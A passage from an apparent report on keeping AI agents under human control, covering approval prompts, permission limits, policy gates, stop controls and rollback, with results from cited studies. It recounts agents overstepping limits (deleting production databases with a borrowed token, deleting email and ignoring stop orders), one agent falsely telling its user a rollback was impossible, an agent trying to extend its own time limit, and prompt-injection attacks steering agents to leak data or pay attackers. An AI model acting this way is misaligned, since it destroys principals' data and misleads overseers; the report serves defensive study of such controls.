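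Principals may also not know why a classifier behaves as it does. When Yang and colleagues switched Claude Code's classifier to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, the classifier missed 1 of the 24 out-of-scope actions instead of 10. It missed fewer because the new model refused to answer at the second stage every time and the product treats a refusal as a block, though the result looked like better judgement. The number of permitted actions blocked also rose, from 23 to 134 out of 224.

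A principal delegates well when she states what the agent may do, knows roughly how often the classifier is wrong and keeps the most serious decisions for herself. She probably has more control than someone who clicks through a hundred approval prompts. A principal who types "clean up the old files" and leaves the rest to the default settings also lets the agent decide which files she meant, and may not realise it.

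### Fewer requests with more in them

The case for fewer requests is strongest for actions that a person can check later and undo, such as an edit to a file with saved earlier versions. Approval is worth requiring when an action is irreversible or when the agent needs an answer that only the principal knows. This is close to what developers wanted in the survey by Wu and colleagues, where 65 per cent wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

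The remaining requests have to show what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and it then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name doesn't indicate the contents, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

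Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one kind and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, with its file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
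| The exact action, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. It did not say that this broke the rule, so the decision stayed with the reviewer. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, whether they saw the log or the stated effect.

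The better prompts take about twice as long to answer. A reviewer who needs 33 seconds for each can answer about 108 an hour, compared with 221 of the short ones. A company that improves its prompts without reducing their number will either slow its agents down or push its reviewers back to clicking without reading.

The agent is a poor source for the statement of effects, just as it is for a closing message. Hossain and colleagues use separate software that records which sources the agent used to build each file, without reading the agent's own account. Such software can miss a connection, so the prompt should also show the actual command and let the reviewer open the evidence. The approval should cover only that command, and the scaffolding should ask again if the file or the recipient changes afterward.

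## Limits on what an agent can do

The principal sets an action limit once, before the work starts, and ordinary software then applies it to every action, whether or not anyone is watching. Monitors and approval gates, by contrast, need a person or a model to judge each action as it comes up. The prepaid card that capped its owner's losses at 50 dollars was an action limit.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

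A principal can tell an agent never to spend more than 50 dollars, or give it a card that holds 50 dollars. The instruction becomes part of the model's input, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to comply. The card caps spending at 50 dollars whatever the model outputs.

This difference comes from how agents are built. A tool call is only text until the scaffolding carries it out, so a check before that step can refuse the call however the model arrived at it. The check enforces the same limits even if an attacker plants instructions in a web page that change what the agent asks for.

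Instructions alone can fail to keep an agent within its principal's policy. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent on a simulated airline's service desk, with the airline's written policy in its prompt. Of the tool calls that changed something, such as a booking, 66.3 per cent broke the policy, or 36.8 per cent on a more lenient reading of the rule about customer confirmation. The agent used a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better, but its principal would still be relying on the model to comply.

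### Kinds of limit

Access rights determine what an agent can reach. An agent usually identifies itself to an outside service with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. The service looks up what the token permits and refuses everything else. A token can be restricted to one project, to certain operations (reading but not deleting, for example) or to a period of time. The general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give each part of a system only the access its task needs.

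Isolation puts the agent in a closed environment, or sandbox, where the operating system blocks any attempt to reach the outside. Software companies use a milder form when they test changes in a staging environment separate from the production environment that serves customers. The separation fails if the two sides share something, as when OpenAI's sandboxed agents exchanged messages through a common store of software packages. Isolation also takes work to maintain. Anthropic points out that every new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

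A budget limits how much money or time an agent can spend. Software keeps a running total and refuses any action that would exceed the limit. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks tool calls against formal rules, gives the example of an account that has spent 60 units out of 100. The software refuses a further payment of 70, and if the task allows a smaller amount, it can work out that 40 would be acceptable. The total has to include payments whose outcome is still unknown, or an agent that retries after a slow response might pay twice. Both the total and the limit also have to be stored where the agent can't edit them. Sakana AI's research agent could change the code that contained its time limit, and it tried to extend the limit.

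A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in a given period, which slows harm but doesn't prevent it. If the mail service had allowed ten deletions a minute, the agent that deleted 590 messages would have needed about an hour, and its user might have noticed the school bulletin disappearing in time to save the rest.

Finally, software can refuse some actions every time. Sankar and colleagues call a rule that does this a "forbid", and no permission overrides it. Claude Code's auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside party. According to Anthropic, a user who wants such an action anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. A hard deny is less certain to work than a forbid, because a classifier has to recognise the action first.

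### From a written policy to a gate

*NOMOS* turns the written policies that many organisations already have into limits on an agent. A language model reads the policy several times and proposes rules, and a majority vote removes the unstable ones. Ordinary software then checks whether each rule can work. A gate uses the surviving rules to allow or block each tool call within microseconds, without consulting a model. The gate relies only on what the user has written and what the tools have returned, so the agent can't get past it by claiming that the user agreed.

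The checking step was essential. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could start. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could use any of eight tools that only read information. The software repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the proposed airline rules and 13 per cent of the retail rules because of structural faults like these.

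Yu and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service and on banking tasks in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads.

| Test | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail: changes that broke the policy | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Banking: attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 0% |
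| Banking: tasks completed during attacks | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Banking: tasks completed without attacks | 79.2% | 70.8% |

In the two customer service tests, the agent completed at least as many tasks with the gate as without it. It completed fewer ordinary banking tasks with the gate, though the drop could be due to chance, since there were only 16 tasks. One of these tasks shows how a limit can block a legitimate request. The policy allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the account number appeared only in the file, so the gate refused the payment. It would refuse an attacker's account number in the same file for the same reason, because it cannot distinguish between the two.

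The same rule also let some unwanted payments through. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made the payment the attacker asked for but sent it to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permits. The attacker gained nothing, but the user lost money she had not meant to spend.

Yu and colleagues also ran the banking test on *Progent* (2025), in which a language model writes new permissions for each request. Attacks succeeded 5.6 per cent of the time, and the agent completed 62.5 per cent of ordinary tasks. In most of the successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill without saying whose account to pay. Permissions based on such a request can't restrict the recipient, but a standing policy can.

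### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the staging environment. The agent found a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway.

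The agent looked for a token with the authority it needed and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also had authority over everything else in the account. With a single command, the agent deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production, and that the deletion took nine seconds while Crane watched. Railway later recovered the data, but in the meantime rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

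The agent had explicit safety rules. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it cited one against guessing and another against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, so the second rule did not literally cover storage volumes, though a careful employee would have understood that the same caution applied. An agent's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms that the rules it cited match the ones in force. He concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A month earlier, Anthropic had described similar behaviour in an agent that met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

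A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, but according to Crane, Railway had no tokens restricted by operation. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed", because Railway offers tokens restricted to one workspace, project or environment. A token for staging alone would have protected the production volume. But if the domains belonged to the production system, the token needed access to production, and restricting it to that environment might not have saved the database.

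Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours, but only in its dashboard, the web page that people use. The agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately until Railway added the delay there too. Abdelwahab now recommends a connection built for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that it makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". That is true only if the agent has no other way in. Sankar and colleagues likewise say that their guarantee holds only if every consequential tool call passes through the monitor.

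### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stockbrokers had to deal with fast, unsupervised software long before AI agents. In late July 2012, the American broker Knight Capital began installing new code on its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server was still running old code that no longer registered when an order was complete, so when customers' orders reached it on 1 August, it kept sending more orders.

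The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how 212 customer orders became 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The firm had plenty of information. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits either, so the person watching it had to remember them.

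Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even pace, they grew by nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect within about a second. The people trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

In 2010, the SEC had already adopted a rule requiring such a block (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). It requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, that fall outside reasonable limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. Brokers must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial checks and review all their controls at least once a year. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

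Several of these requirements would suit AI agents. Each action should be checked immediately before it leaves the principal's systems, because only a check at that point also catches faults in the software that produced the action. The limit has to apply to the total as well as to each action. Whoever bears the loss should control the limit, so it should not be kept in a file that the agent can edit.

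But trading orders are far more uniform than an agent's actions. Every order has a price and a quantity, so software can add up thousands of them and compare the sum with a threshold. An agent's actions have no common unit, and one call can do more damage than a million others. Most of the limits that would have saved Knight would not have helped PocketOS.

| Limit | Knight Capital | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
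| Cap on total value | Would have worked | No use, since a deletion has no price |
| Cap on actions per minute | Would have reduced the loss | No use, since one call was enough |
| Comparison of actions with the original request | Would have worked, with 212 orders in and millions out | Only if software could tell that the task didn't call for a deletion |
| Permission only for the operations the job needs | No use, since the router's job was to send orders | Would have worked |

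### Limits have to be foreseen

Nobody can forbid an action they haven't thought of. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, warns that its rules are an executable policy, not proof that the policy is complete. Results from Sankar and colleagues support this. In simulated customer service, agents made at least 33 tool calls that the formal rules forbade when running without their system, and none with it. Yet a language model acting as judge still found breaches of the written policy in 6.5 per cent of conversations with the system, compared with 9.7 per cent without it. The judge made some mistakes, but the formal rules also covered only the part of the policy that software could enforce.

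Knight had the same difficulty. According to the SEC, its compliance review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. It fixed that fault but did not check whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

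The best reply is to list what the agent may do and refuse everything else. In *LEANGUARD*, the gate allows a call only if

(at least one permit applies) and (every requirement is met) and (no forbid applies) and (no check fails for lack of information).

Whoever writes such rules has to foresee what the work involves, which is easier than foreseeing every way it can go wrong. PocketOS could have prevented an agent from deleting a database to fix a credential without anyone imagining that it would. Its staff needed only to know that the token was for domains and to be able to limit it to that use.

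### Limits make agents less useful

Refusing everything that isn't on a list can stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. In one test, Sankar and colleagues allowed agents to read a customer's own records and public data but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because the agents couldn't finish tasks that required a change. In the telecoms part of the test, where ordinary tasks needed no changes, the agents did as well as before.

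Limits reduce task success much less when they fit the job. In the customer service tests, where the rules came from the organisations' own policies, average task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when the gate only refused forbidden calls. It fell to 70.9 per cent when the gate also returned the rule the agent had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

Limits can also help an agent finish its work. If an agent wrongly cancels a booking, it may be unable to restore the booking, and the task then fails. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues that blocking such an action keeps the task recoverable. Yu and colleagues report that the paper's four hand-written gates raised the success rate of an older model, GPT-4o mini, on the airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. The effect is probably smaller for models that make fewer mistakes.

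### Users loosen limits

People remove restrictions that slow them down. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Five per cent allowed any command at all, and another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as permissive. A seemingly narrow rule that allows Python, for example, lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes a database. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts switched off.

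Agents can loosen limits too. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, but Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt.

The June figures measure how people respond to approval prompts, not how often they broaden a token's permissions or take an agent out of its sandbox. Approval prompts interrupt people many times a day, and a well-fitted token or sandbox interrupts them less. A deployer can also set some limits that users can't change. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores standing permissions broad enough to run any code, and Railway lets administrators disable certain actions for everyone else in a workspace.

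Loosening an agent's limits doesn't always mean losing control of it. A principal who knowingly gives an agent more freedom is using her authority over it, but she has to be able to see the limits to judge them. Crane didn't knowingly give his agent more freedom. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make clear which kind of token to pick.

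### Adjusting limits with logs

Logs help a principal find limits that are too tight. Before putting a set of rules into use, Yu and colleagues replay them over recorded runs in which the agent, working without a gate, completed the task properly. A rule that would have blocked much of that work is probably faulty. In one trial, a rule applied to one tool would have refused 95.9 per cent of the calls in successful runs. The same rule did no harm when applied to another tool, so they could correct it for the first tool and keep it for the second.

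A limit that is too loose is harder to spot than one that is too tight, because it produces no refusals. The principal can compare what a token permits with what the agent has used it for. If months of log entries show only changes to domains, she can probably withdraw the token's other permissions. She should check first, because a permission needed only once a year, such as the right to restore a backup, will also look unnecessary.

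She also has to read some of the calls that the gate allowed. In the banking test, the payments made to familiar payees at an attacker's request broke no rule, so a log of refusals would not contain them. Someone would have to find them by comparing payments with what the user had asked for.

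## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

A principal who finds an unwanted payment in her agent's log wants to stop the agent from making another and get the money back. In the argument from transparency to control, premise 5 is that she has the authority and means to intervene, and premise 6 is that intervening changes the outcome.

Pausing suspends an agent so that it can later continue the task from the same point. Stopping ends the run. Undoing reverses actions the agent has already taken, which pausing and stopping leave in place. If a user stops the newsletter agent after 300 of its 590 deletions, she saves 290 messages but still has to recover the other 300.

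### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, watched an agent delete her email and could not stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the conversation to fit the model's input limit, and her instruction was lost.

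Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes a screenshot of her chat with the agent. The agent posted its commands as it ran them, including one to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except what was on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept posting commands, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI incident database entry, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

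Yue could see the commands, understood that they were wrong, and noticed in time to save the rest of her inbox. Premises 1 to 4 were therefore true, at least for the messages the agent had not yet reached. Premise 5 was false until she got to the computer, and until then she was a real-life example of the passenger in the car with glass walls. This account is based on her own posts, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that the episode was not real.

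PC Gamer quotes a reply saying that the word "stop" alone would have worked, though she might have had to repeat it for each queued task. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three orders she typed among the phrases that abort a run, though the developers presumably added them later. By default, the software passes any other message sent during a run to the model as guidance for its next step.

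OpenClaw's software therefore ends the run when a user types a phrase on the list, whatever the model would have done, but it treats a similar phrase that isn't on the list as one more instruction to the model. The model had already lost an instruction that evening. A user in a panic can't be expected to remember which phrases are on the list, so a stop button that bypasses the model is a better design.

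### What a stop has to reach

When a user presses stop, the agent's work may be going on in several places:

- Running commands. A program that the agent started in the background can outlive the run. OpenClaw's advice is to ask the agent to kill such a program, so this kind of stop depends on the agent's cooperation.
- Queued jobs, which start as soon as the current one ends.
- Sub-agents, which may carry on after the agent that started them has finished.
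- Scheduled tasks. Willison quotes Anthropic's description of Cowork, an agent for general office work. If the computer is asleep when a task is due, Cowork runs the task when the computer wakes, so closing the laptop only postpones it.
- Requests already sent. A shop will process an order even if the agent that placed it no longer exists.

Which agents stop can depend on the command the user chooses. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that typing "/stop" in the chat clears the queue and cancels the active sub-agents. One of the commands that other programs can send to OpenClaw ends the main run but leaves its sub-agents working. If "/stop" fails to reach some sub-agents, OpenClaw reports an error with how many stopped and how many did not. This transparency is useful because a user who saw only "stopped" would have no reason to look for sub-agents that were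 still running.

Killing OpenClaw's processes, Yue's last resort, might not stop the work for good today. If someone restarts the program soon afterward, interrupted sub-agents resume automatically. That is convenient after a power cut, but the software can't easily distinguish a crash from a user killing everything in alarm, so she may find that the work she meant to end has started again.

### Stopping halfway

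Suppose Ana asks her agent to move her to a different hotel. The agent cancels the old room and then books the new one. If she presses stop between the two steps, she has no room. Pausing only after both steps would avoid this, but if the agent were sending out her passport number, she would want it to stop at once. A good stop control therefore needs both settings, and the user has to know which one she needs.

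Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured what happens when agents continue from a half-finished state. They studied recordings of agents that write short programs to use simulated shopping, mail and payment services. A program might fill a shopping cart, save a delivery address and then order the goods. If the order fails, the cart and the address have already changed, but the agent sees only an error message, so it writes a new version of the program and starts over.

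In a sample of 200 failures, the databases showed that part of the work had taken effect in 145. In 30 of the 143 cases that could be judged, the agent did harm as it tried to recover. The rate was 24.6 per cent when weighted to represent the whole collection of recordings. Twenty of the 30 agents duplicated something, four deleted data unrelated to the task, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. None had repaired the damage by the end of the run. The rate was lower for models from 2025 and 2026, at 14.6 per cent, but most of those recordings came from one fairly small model.

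A programming error caused these interruptions, not a person pressing stop, and some of the agents might have ordered the wrong product even without them. But pressing stop can leave a task half-finished in the same way, which creates the same danger when someone tells the agent to continue.

The usual protection against duplicates is to give each operation an identifier, so that a service ignores a second request with the same identifier. In a small trial, Trofimov and Novikov had the model supply the identifiers, and harm did not detectably fall, because the model gave a repeated operation a new identifier. Software could compare the contents of requests instead. On the recordings, this would have matched every harmful request in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, depending on how strict the comparison was. But in 30 cases it would also have matched requests that the task required. For example,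 an agent that empties a cart may need to repeat an earlier request to add a product.

### Checking after the action

If undoing worked reliably, principals would not need to catch every mistake beforehand. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that people check what an agent has done instead of what it is about to do, because a result is often easier to judge than the code that will produce it. They concede that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

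Because the check comes after the agent has acted, Patil and colleagues add two safeguards. The user can undo an action where that is possible. Where it isn't, "damage confinement" limits the possible damage in advance, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse to give the agent access to her bank account.

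The program GoEX offers two kinds of undo. In reversal, a language model writes an opposite for each action. For database and file operations, GoEX can test both actions on a small imitation database or a copy of the folder to check whether the second cancels the first. For requests to outside services, it records which opposites worked, so that the model should be wrong about each one "at most once". In versioning, GoEX keeps the old state, or holds a database change open until the user confirms it. Versioning guarantees the undo, but it takes more storage and computing power, and other users of the database may have to wait. Reversal avoids the waiting but depends on the model finding the right opposite.

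GoEX's confinement was crude. It searched the user's request for the name of a service, such as Slack, and released only that service's credentials. The paper also presents a design but does not measure how often recovery succeeds, which is typical of the field. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works dealt with rollback and that researchers almost never measured whether recovery succeeded.

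### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. Software makes the copy before the agent acts and restores it if the result is bad. Nobody has to understand what the agent did, but restoring the copy also erases any good work done since it was made.

To undo an error, the principal has to restore a snapshot from before it, which may be much older than the first sign of trouble. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to the failure. The median error came 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and a visible symptom was 67 per cent of the run. In a run of 100 steps, an error at step 18 would surface at about step 85. If the software took a snapshot at the start and then every 25 steps, only the first snapshot would predate the error.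 The principal can use a trace to find how far back to go.

The agent also keeps a text record of what it has done so far. If the software restores the files but not this record, the agent may assume that work is complete when it no longer exists. The agent may also repeat a payment that already went through if the software restores the record but not the outside world, and Wang and colleagues note this fault in current systems. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together.

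Even a perfectly restored agent may repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. AgentRewind tries to prevent this by keeping a memory of the failed attempt. Something flagged a deviation in 31 per cent of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, but no response removed the faulty state.

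### Transactions

In a transaction, the agent's changes take effect together or not at all. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that applies this idea to a whole task:

1. The agent works on a shadow copy of the files.
2. The software puts outgoing messages and other outside requests in an outbox and doesn't send them.
3. The software checks the changes and the outbox together against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the organisation's policy.
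4. If they pass, the software replaces the real files and sends the contents of the outbox. If they fail, it discards both.

Checking an agent's pending changes together can expose harm that is hard to see in single steps. For example, a clean-up command inside a permitted folder looks harmless, but the list of pending changes shows how many files the command would delete before it runs.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks they constructed. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. They also ran 15 rollback trials, based on five scripted failures, and checked whether the work could resume afterwards.

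| Method | Median rollback time | Median differences left | Trials that could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 milliseconds | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset with clean-up | 22 milliseconds | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git left some files in place because it ignores files that nobody has told it to track. The fuller clean-up removed those files but did not reverse a change to file permissions. People who rely on Git to undo changes may not know about either gap.

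These are good results, but the test was small and scripted, and they cover only changes that pass through Cordon. Some tasks also can't be completed if every action is held for a single release at the end. For example, if an agent needs a colleague's answer to continue, it has to email the question before the task is finished. Once the email is sent, Cordon can only keep a record of it and help repair any harm.

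### Compensating actions

Once an action has reached the outside world, the only option left is to offset it with a second action, such as a refund or a cancellation. Database engineers have used this approach, which they call a "saga", since 1987. If an agent books a flight, then a hotel, then a car, and the trip is called off, it cancels the bookings in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

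*POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that can reverse their own actions. SagaLLM uses a language model to write compensating actions while it plans the task, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS has a separate "Undo Agent" that keeps a list of the actions taken and reverses them. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect such a rollback only after the event. Its own method works out the recovery steps before the action and shows them to whoever has to approve it. For example, an approval prompt could state how the agent would reverse a booking.

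Compensating for an agent's actions requires an accurate record of them. An agent that refunds a payment that never went through gives money away. Trofimov and Novikov found that agents that deleted things without guidance caused new harm.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an application and had ordered a code freeze, during which nothing should change. The freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin later complained that he had no way to enforce one.

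The agent then gave Lemkin false information about recovery. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him as saying that the agent told him a rollback was impossible and claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database. He used the rollback anyway, and it worked. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide had already stated that a rollback would reverse "any database changes".

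Unlike Yue, who could see what was happening but lacked the means to stop it, Lemkin could undo the deletion, but the agent told him he could not. An agent's statement about what its principal can undo deserves no more trust than its closing message. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. Dhanorkar and colleagues later repeated the agent's mistake by listing the Replit deletion among "irreversible errors".

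Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an improved rollback, automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Rollback is not always available, however. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

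### Ten everyday actions

*POLAR* explains that in automated planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. Few actions that involve other people meet this standard, because no further action can make someone forget what they have read. In practice, a principal needs to know what undoing an action would require and which effects would remain.

| Action | Can the principal undo it? | What may remain |
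|---|---|---|
| Editing a file in a folder that keeps versions | Yes, while the old version exists | Decisions made from the wrong version |
| Deleting an email | Yes, until the service empties the bin | A missed deadline |
| Moving an appointment | Yes, until the appointment | A guest who saw the wrong time |
| Deleting a database | Yes, from a backup that survived | A gap since the last backup |
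| Posting in a team chat | Partly, by deleting the message | What colleagues have read |
| Ordering shoes | Partly, by cancelling or returning them | Postage and delay |
| Paying a bill | Partly, if the payee or the bank returns the money | Fees, or a dispute |
| Booking a non-refundable room | No, unless the hotel makes an exception | The loss of the price |
| Sending an email | No, except for a short time on some services | What the recipient knows |
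| Publishing a password | No, though she can replace the password | Whatever anyone did with it |

The principal can restore the earlier state after any of the first four actions. For the next three, she depends on a second action and often on someone else's goodwill. The last three cannot be undone in practice.

An action's place in the table depends partly on how people have set up the system. The PocketOS deletion was much harder to reverse because the backups were in the same storage volume as the database. A runtime like GoEX can save a copy of each message before deleting it, which makes deletion reversible even on a mail service that offers no undo. If a company's mail server held every message from an agent for ten minutes, sending an email would move up the table, although someone would have to check the messages within those ten minutes.

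### More time to notice

Rollback gives a principal more time to act on a harm, so a record she reads late can still be useful. It doesn't help her notice the harm any faster.

Suppose a principal reads her agent's log once a week and has a 39 per cent chance of noticing a particular bad action each time. That is the rate at which programmers fixed silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Her chance of noticing the action in time to undo it depends on how long it can be undone.

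| How long the undo lasts | Weekly readings in that time | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | 0% |
| 1 day | One, if it falls on the right day | 6% |
| 7 days | One | 39% |
| 28 days | Four | 86% |

Reading the same log the same way is useless for repairing the first kind of action but valuable for repairing the last. The 86 per cent figure is optimistic because it is based on each reading being an independent chance to catch the error, and someone who misses an error once may well miss it again. But other clues also appear over time, such as a parent asking about the missing school bulletin.

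Undoing an agent's action late can also remove later changes that the principal wants to keep. Replit's rollback discards all changes after the chosen point, including the user's own. If a company takes 100 bookings a day and restores a database from 28 days ago, it loses 2,800 bookings, unless it can add them back from another record. A log that identifies the bad change precisely reduces this loss, because the principal can reverse that change and leave the rest alone. Keeping deleted data for longer so that it can be restored also means keeping confidential material that someone may have had good reason to delete.

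### The case against kill switches and rollback

In *Regulating AI Agents*, a law article on the EU's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will be effective for agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so someone has to foresee and specify those events. This will often be impossible when an agent is working alone in a novel situation. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist if the agent has taken consequential and irreversible actions.

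The argument that a kill switch depends on foreseeing what should trigger it applies mainly to automatic switches. Yue could see that her inbox was disappearing without a list of triggers, but she needed a way to stop the agent from her phone. An automatic switch can also respond to the number of actions, without anyone foreseeing their cause. A rule that paused a mail agent after 50 deletions would probably have saved most of her messages. But it would have missed the PocketOS deletion, which took one command, and would miss the publication of a single password. The argument is therefore strong when one unforeseen action does all the damage, but weaker when damage builds up.

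Novel actions are less of a problem for rollback, because a snapshot restores a folder whether or not anyone imagined what the agent would do there. Someone still has to know which places the agent can reach, since a snapshot of a folder won't restore a mailbox. The objection is weak for the first four actions in the list of ten, because the state before the action is usually safe enough, but it holds for the last three. For the middle three, the outcome depends on people the principal doesn't control, such as a payee who may refuse to return the money.

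How much a principal can undo depends on what the agent does. She can reverse most of a coding agent's actions in a versioned folder, but few of the actions of an agent that answers a company's letters. A short task can also include both reversible and irreversible actions. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a fault by reading logs, which happen to contain a secret key, and then prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Reading and summarising the logs changes nothing that needs undoing. But if the summary contains the key, posting it discloses the key, and deleting the post afterwards would not make the key safe. Cordon holds the message in the outbox until software has checked where its text came from, so the principal can still stop it from being posted.

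## Combining the controls, and what the law requires

No single control suits every action. Approval gates use up a person's attention, action limits require someone to foresee what they should cover, and rollback can't recall a message that the recipient has read. A principal has to decide which actions get which controls, based mainly on how much harm an action could do, whether anyone can undo it, and how many similar actions the agent takes.

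### Matching controls to actions

Suppose an agent in a small firm's office takes 2,000 actions a day. Of these, 1,980 are reversible and logged, such as filing documents, editing drafts and moving internal appointments. Another 18 are costly, such as orders and payments that the firm could recover only in part. The other two are irreversible, such as sending a customer a confidential file.

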